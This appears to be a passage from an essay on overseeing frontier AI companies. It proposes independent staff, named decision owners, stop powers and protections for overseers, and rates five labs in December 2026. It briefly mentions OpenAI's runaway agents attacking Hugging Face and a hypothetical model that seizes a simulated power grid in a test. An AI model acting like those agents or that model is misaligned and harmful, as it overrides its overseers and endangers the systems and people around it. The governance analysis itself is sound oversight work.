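| Overseers can detect a serious problem | Technical staff who work for the overseers and can read incident logs | How many there are, who can dismiss them, and the terms of their access | Problems they raised before management did |
| They can challenge the decision | A named owner for each major decision, who must answer objections in writing beforehand | A public list of decisions and owners | Decisions that changed after an objection, and objectors who still have their jobs a year later |
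| They can stop it in time | Authority outside management to halt training, internal use and release | The full text of the contract or bylaw | A dated stop, or a drill that outsiders watched |
| They lose something if they fail | An outside review, after each serious incident, of what the overseers knew and did | The reviewer's terms, and the overseers' pay and other interests | A published review that cost somebody a post or a fee |
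| Their power survives its use | Protection from dismissal during a stop and for some time after it | Every way of removing them, and the votes each one needs | Overseers who stopped something profitable and kept their posts |

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a filter for what companies publish about such arrangements. An answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that somebody else could measure, and a means of stopping that someone has used or tested under observation, or else an admission that nobody has done so. They would publish anything less as a non-answer and name the company. Zico Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's safety committee does fairly well by this standard. It includes a named person, a number (two requests for delay) and a power that has been used, and lacks only the dates.

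### Staff who work for the overseers

An outside researcher listed several changes that would make Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust more reassuring. The researcher thought Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build AGI, but credited its executives rather than the trust. The researcher mainly proposed that the trust have full-time staff independent of the company, and that some trustees work on it full time. The researcher also wanted someone on Anthropic's alignment team to report directly to the trustees. Ideally, the trust would employ that person, who would own no shares and whom Anthropic could not fire.

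Anthropic could easily pay for ten specialists. At $1 million each, they would cost $10 million a year, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Security is a more serious concern, because each additional person who can read the logs might leak them or lose a password.

An Anthropic employee with about ten years' experience on nonprofit boards and oversight committees found this line of criticism frustrating. The employee thought outsiders were reasoning from first principles about structures they didn't understand, in a field where clever people have learned a great deal from long and sometimes hostile experience. Boards normally leave daily management to managers for good reasons. Overseers who run their own investigations can become a second management, and the original managers may then tell them less.

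The researcher replied that a board working as boards normally do would be much too weak to govern a company building transformative AI. The events of 2026 support this view, since there is no public sign that OpenAI's part-time safety committee heard about the company's runaway agents until after they had attacked Hugging Face.

Another proposal was for the trustees to choose new directors and tell Anthropic's leaders only after deciding. The researcher thought this would have serious drawbacks and wasn't sure about recommending it. It would probably produce more independent directors but also some bad surprises, since the people who work with a director every week often know things that trustees don't.

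### Named owners and written objections

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person, rather than a committee, to be responsible for each consequential decision. Before anyone acts, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Someone would later add what happened. The public would see only a summary. The record has to cover more than releases, because earlier choices, such as which incidents to class as minor, can determine the outcome long before a release date.

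Some companies already name who makes decisions about risk or release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares who decides at each developer, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides on release. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function", and xAI's doesn't define who decides.

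The best argument against naming people is that it changes how they behave. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An executive whose name is on the record may choose whatever is easiest to defend, which could mean following a weak test exactly. They would therefore review whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence available, and defend a careful one that turned out badly. This helps, but reviewers who know about a disaster will always see the warning signs more easily.

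For OpenAI, Not For Private Gain has made the most specific request for disclosure. It wants the company's first annual report on its mission to cover eight subjects:

1. what counts as a "safety and security" decision;
2. when and how the safety committee has used its authority;
3. what money, staff and technology the committee has;
4. how it learned of the incidents of 2026, and what it did about them;
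5. how directors who sit on both boards handle their two sets of duties;
6. how OpenAI would keep its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first;
7. whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing;
8. how the board decides which directors are independent.

Most of these would take a paragraph each. The promise to help a rival would take more, because OpenAI would have to work out who decides whether another project is close enough and careful enough. Nobody seems to have asked that question in public for years.

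Apart from embarrassment, the one real drawback of disclosing who can stop what is that an ambitious executive or a foreign government could learn whom to pressure. But OpenAI's executives, the people the committee most needs to restrain, already know how it works, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from everyone else.

### An outsider who can stop work

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic can inspect and publish, within limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn them into supervisors by giving them independent funding, from a common fund that all participating laboratories pay into, and the authority to halt a published list of three actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents work outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the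 company's board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Companies could begin by adopting the arrangement through contracts, and legislation would come later.

They test any such supervisor by asking who can fire it and "who pays the pension". They also admit that a supervisor with every power can still fail. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

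A supervisor who stops too much is also expensive, and a company that signed alone would bear that expense while its rivals did not. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the power to stop take effect only when an agreed number of laboratories have signed. This protects each company from being put at a disadvantage by signing first, but it also lets each one express support while waiting for the others to sign.

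The paper also proposes that each company publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents the team had fixed in advance. If a company finishes a model every 60 days and its reviewers need 90 days for each, they can check only two of every three models. The unchecked models add to what the paper calls review debt, meaning problems in one generation that nobody has assessed before work on the next begins.

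Publishing the two figures takes little effort, but the length of a review doesn't show how good it was, and a company can make its figures look better by redefining when training starts or what a review includes. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this to happen "from the day they matter". They therefore propose that each company also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next big step. That rule seems more valuable than the two figures, because people can point to a specific breach, while a company can easily explain away a worsening ratio.

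### Should guardians have as much power as possible?

Fried and Reiter warn that guardians who do too much could be "worse than useless", which is the best argument against reading the list of requirements as a demand for guardians whom nobody can overrule.

Foolish guardians could do only limited harm with a power to pause work for a week, but they could do a great deal with a power to close a project for good or dismiss a chief executive without notice. So guardians could have a strong power to pause work briefly and a weaker one to extend the pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar, a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal.

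Shareholders could keep their right to remove the guardians, but be unable to use it during a pause or for a year afterwards unless an arbitrator found misconduct. Bad guardians would therefore sometimes stay for an extra year. Guardians could also create a long pause by ordering short ones back to back, so the rules would have to limit how many they can order without outside approval.

None of this restrains staff who threaten to leave. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, the *Harvard Law Review* survey that includes the chapter on amoral drift, predicts that both OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards maximising profit.

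The researcher who wanted staff for Anthropic's trustees also proposed that Dario Amodei tell employees clearly that he would not manoeuvre aggressively against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him. He would also tell employees not to join an effort to undermine either body. Much of his power comes from employees' loyalty, so saying this in advance would weaken his position in a later fight. He may already have said it privately, though the researcher doubted it, and outsiders could check only a public pledge.

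A chief executive's pledge not to fight the board is easy to make but weak, because it requires nothing of him until a conflict arises. If he sincerely believed then that the board was about to wreck the company, he would feel obliged to fight, and many people would want him to. He could also keep his word and say nothing while the staff revolted without him. Still, a public pledge would make it harder for him to lead the revolt, and employees would know beforehand that the board's authority is supposed to be real.

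Employees can also commit in advance to resign under certain conditions. The Anthropic employee who defended the trust has listed events that would lead to resignation, including the abolition of the trust without a good replacement and a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy. If fifty senior researchers published similar lists, Anthropic would lose people it needs by removing the guardians. The lists would have to be specific, though. One reader asked the employee what could count as a violation if the February 2026 rewrite of the policy did not.

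### Five days before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on a Wednesday and expects it to bring in $20 million a day. On the Friday before, an engineer runs a final test in which the model tries to take control of a simulated power grid. Earlier models always failed this test, but this one succeeds in 3 of 40 attempts, which may mean that it has a dangerous new ability or that the simulator is faulty.

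Under a weak arrangement, the engineer reports the test result to her manager, who is preparing a launch, and the overseers learn of it in their next quarterly briefing, if at all. In a company that met the requirements, the result would go automatically to the overseers' own staff on Friday evening, whatever the manager thought of it.

On Saturday the engineer, an embedded evaluator and the overseers' analyst can each file an objection. The executive responsible for the release has to answer any objection in writing before the release goes ahead. He writes that the simulator is probably at fault, and he may well be right.

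Somebody has to be able to stop the release by Sunday without first winning that argument. The overseer on duty can order a seven-day pause, which would cost at most $140 million, and less if customers buy a week later. If the pause would prevent a $10 billion disaster, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of that disaster is above 1.4 percent. This policy would be a good one even though most pauses ordered under it would turn out to be false alarms.

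She also has to be willing to use the power. If she pauses the release over a faulty simulator, everyone will know by Thursday. If she does nothing and the model is dangerous, the harm may come months later and have many other causes. Caution is therefore the riskier choice for her personally, unless somebody will review what she knew on Sunday. That review gives her a reason to take the warning as seriously as the launch date.

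She orders the pause. On Monday several hundred employees sign a letter against it, a large investor calls for the overseers to be removed, and a rival starts offering employees jobs. Whether the pause holds depends mostly on what the company arranged beforehand. It is more likely to hold if the overseers can publish a short reason at once, if nobody can dismiss them that week, and if the chief executive has promised not to lead a revolt. It also helps that the pause ends automatically after seven days, because people are less likely to resign over a short pause than over the future of the company.

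Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as meaning that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so an alliance between them might win a dispute with it.

In this story the engineers find a fault in the simulator, and the model comes out a week late. The arrangement still worked, because nobody could have known on Sunday whether the three successes were real, and it would have done the same thing if they had been.

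### Why the weakest step matters most

The pause holds only if the overseers learn of the result, somebody objects, somebody has the power to stop the release, that person chooses to use it, and the decision survives the reaction. If each step has a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, all five work about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If the overseers usually give in to a revolt, so that the last step works only 30 percent of the time, all five work about 20 percent of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.3).

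If a company in that position perfected one of its strong steps, for instance by hiring the best evaluators in the world, the figure would rise only to about 22 percent. Raising the weak step from 30 to 40 percent would bring it to 26 percent. Companies are likely to improve whatever is easiest, and testing is easier to improve than the board's ability to survive a revolt.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such probabilities. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because one hostile chief executive could damage all of them. If the five steps that each work 90 percent of the time always failed together, the whole chain would work 90 percent of the time, and if no two ever failed together, it would work 50 percent of the time. However the failures overlap, a step that works 30 percent of the time limits the chain to at most 30 percent.

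Failures that occur together can also make an arrangement look better than it is. Suppose managers cooperate in nine cases out of ten, and each of the five steps then works 99 percent of the time. In the tenth case they resist, and each step works only 10 percent of the time. Each step still works about 90 percent of the time on average, and the whole chain holds about 86 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent if the steps failed independently. But when managers resist, the chain holds once in 100,000 times. A company could therefore build a long and honest record of successful pauses that gives outsiders almost no evidence about what happens when managers resist, which is the case they most need to know about.

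### Five companies in December 2026

The ratings below measure what each company has made public against the five requirements. "Not met" means that the published rules lack the provision or leave the matter to management. "Not public" means that a company refers to some arrangement but doesn't describe it well enough for anyone to judge it. For Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, the ratings are based mostly on evidence the Future of Life Institute gathered up to June, so they may miss later improvements.

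| Requirement | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers can detect a problem | Partly met | Partly met | Not public | Not public | Not met |
| They can challenge the decision | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| They can stop it in time | Partly met | Partly met | Not public | Not met | Not met |
| They lose something if they fail | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
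| Their power survives its use | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

No company fully meets any requirement. OpenAI comes closest to meeting the requirement on stopping a release. Its rating would improve if it published the contract that defines its committee's authority and showed that this authority covers internal tests. It partly meets the requirement of having something to lose, because California has sued the Foundation, though not the directors.

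Anthropic's rating for stopping work in time is generous. Its trustees have no general power to halt a release. But under the April 2026 version of its safety policy, both the board and the trustees must approve the risk report if Anthropic goes ahead largely because its models add little to the danger its competitors already pose. That gives the trustees a veto in a case that could easily arise. However, Anthropic decides when the case has arisen, and its board can rewrite the policy. The rating for whether the trustees' power would survive is also uncertain, because the trust agreement is unpublished.

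Four companies look alike in the table on challenging decisions, but they differ in practice. The Future of Life Institute scored companies' written whistleblowing policies out of 10 and gave Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Only Anthropic offered fully anonymous reporting that lets investigators write back, but it scored zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, where OpenAI and Google both scored 10. None of the five promised to keep watching for retaliation after an investigation ended. Good policies also don't guarantee good conduct. Meta won an emergency arbitration ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach.

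Reuters reports that by December 31 all five companies are to announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The outside auditors promised under the White House accord are due by the same date. The accord isn't binding, so these promises haven't changed any rating. If the auditors can read incident logs and publish what they find, the companies with the weakest ratings could improve quickly on detection. Auditors still couldn't stop a release, so Meta and SpaceX would also have to give someone outside management the power to do so.
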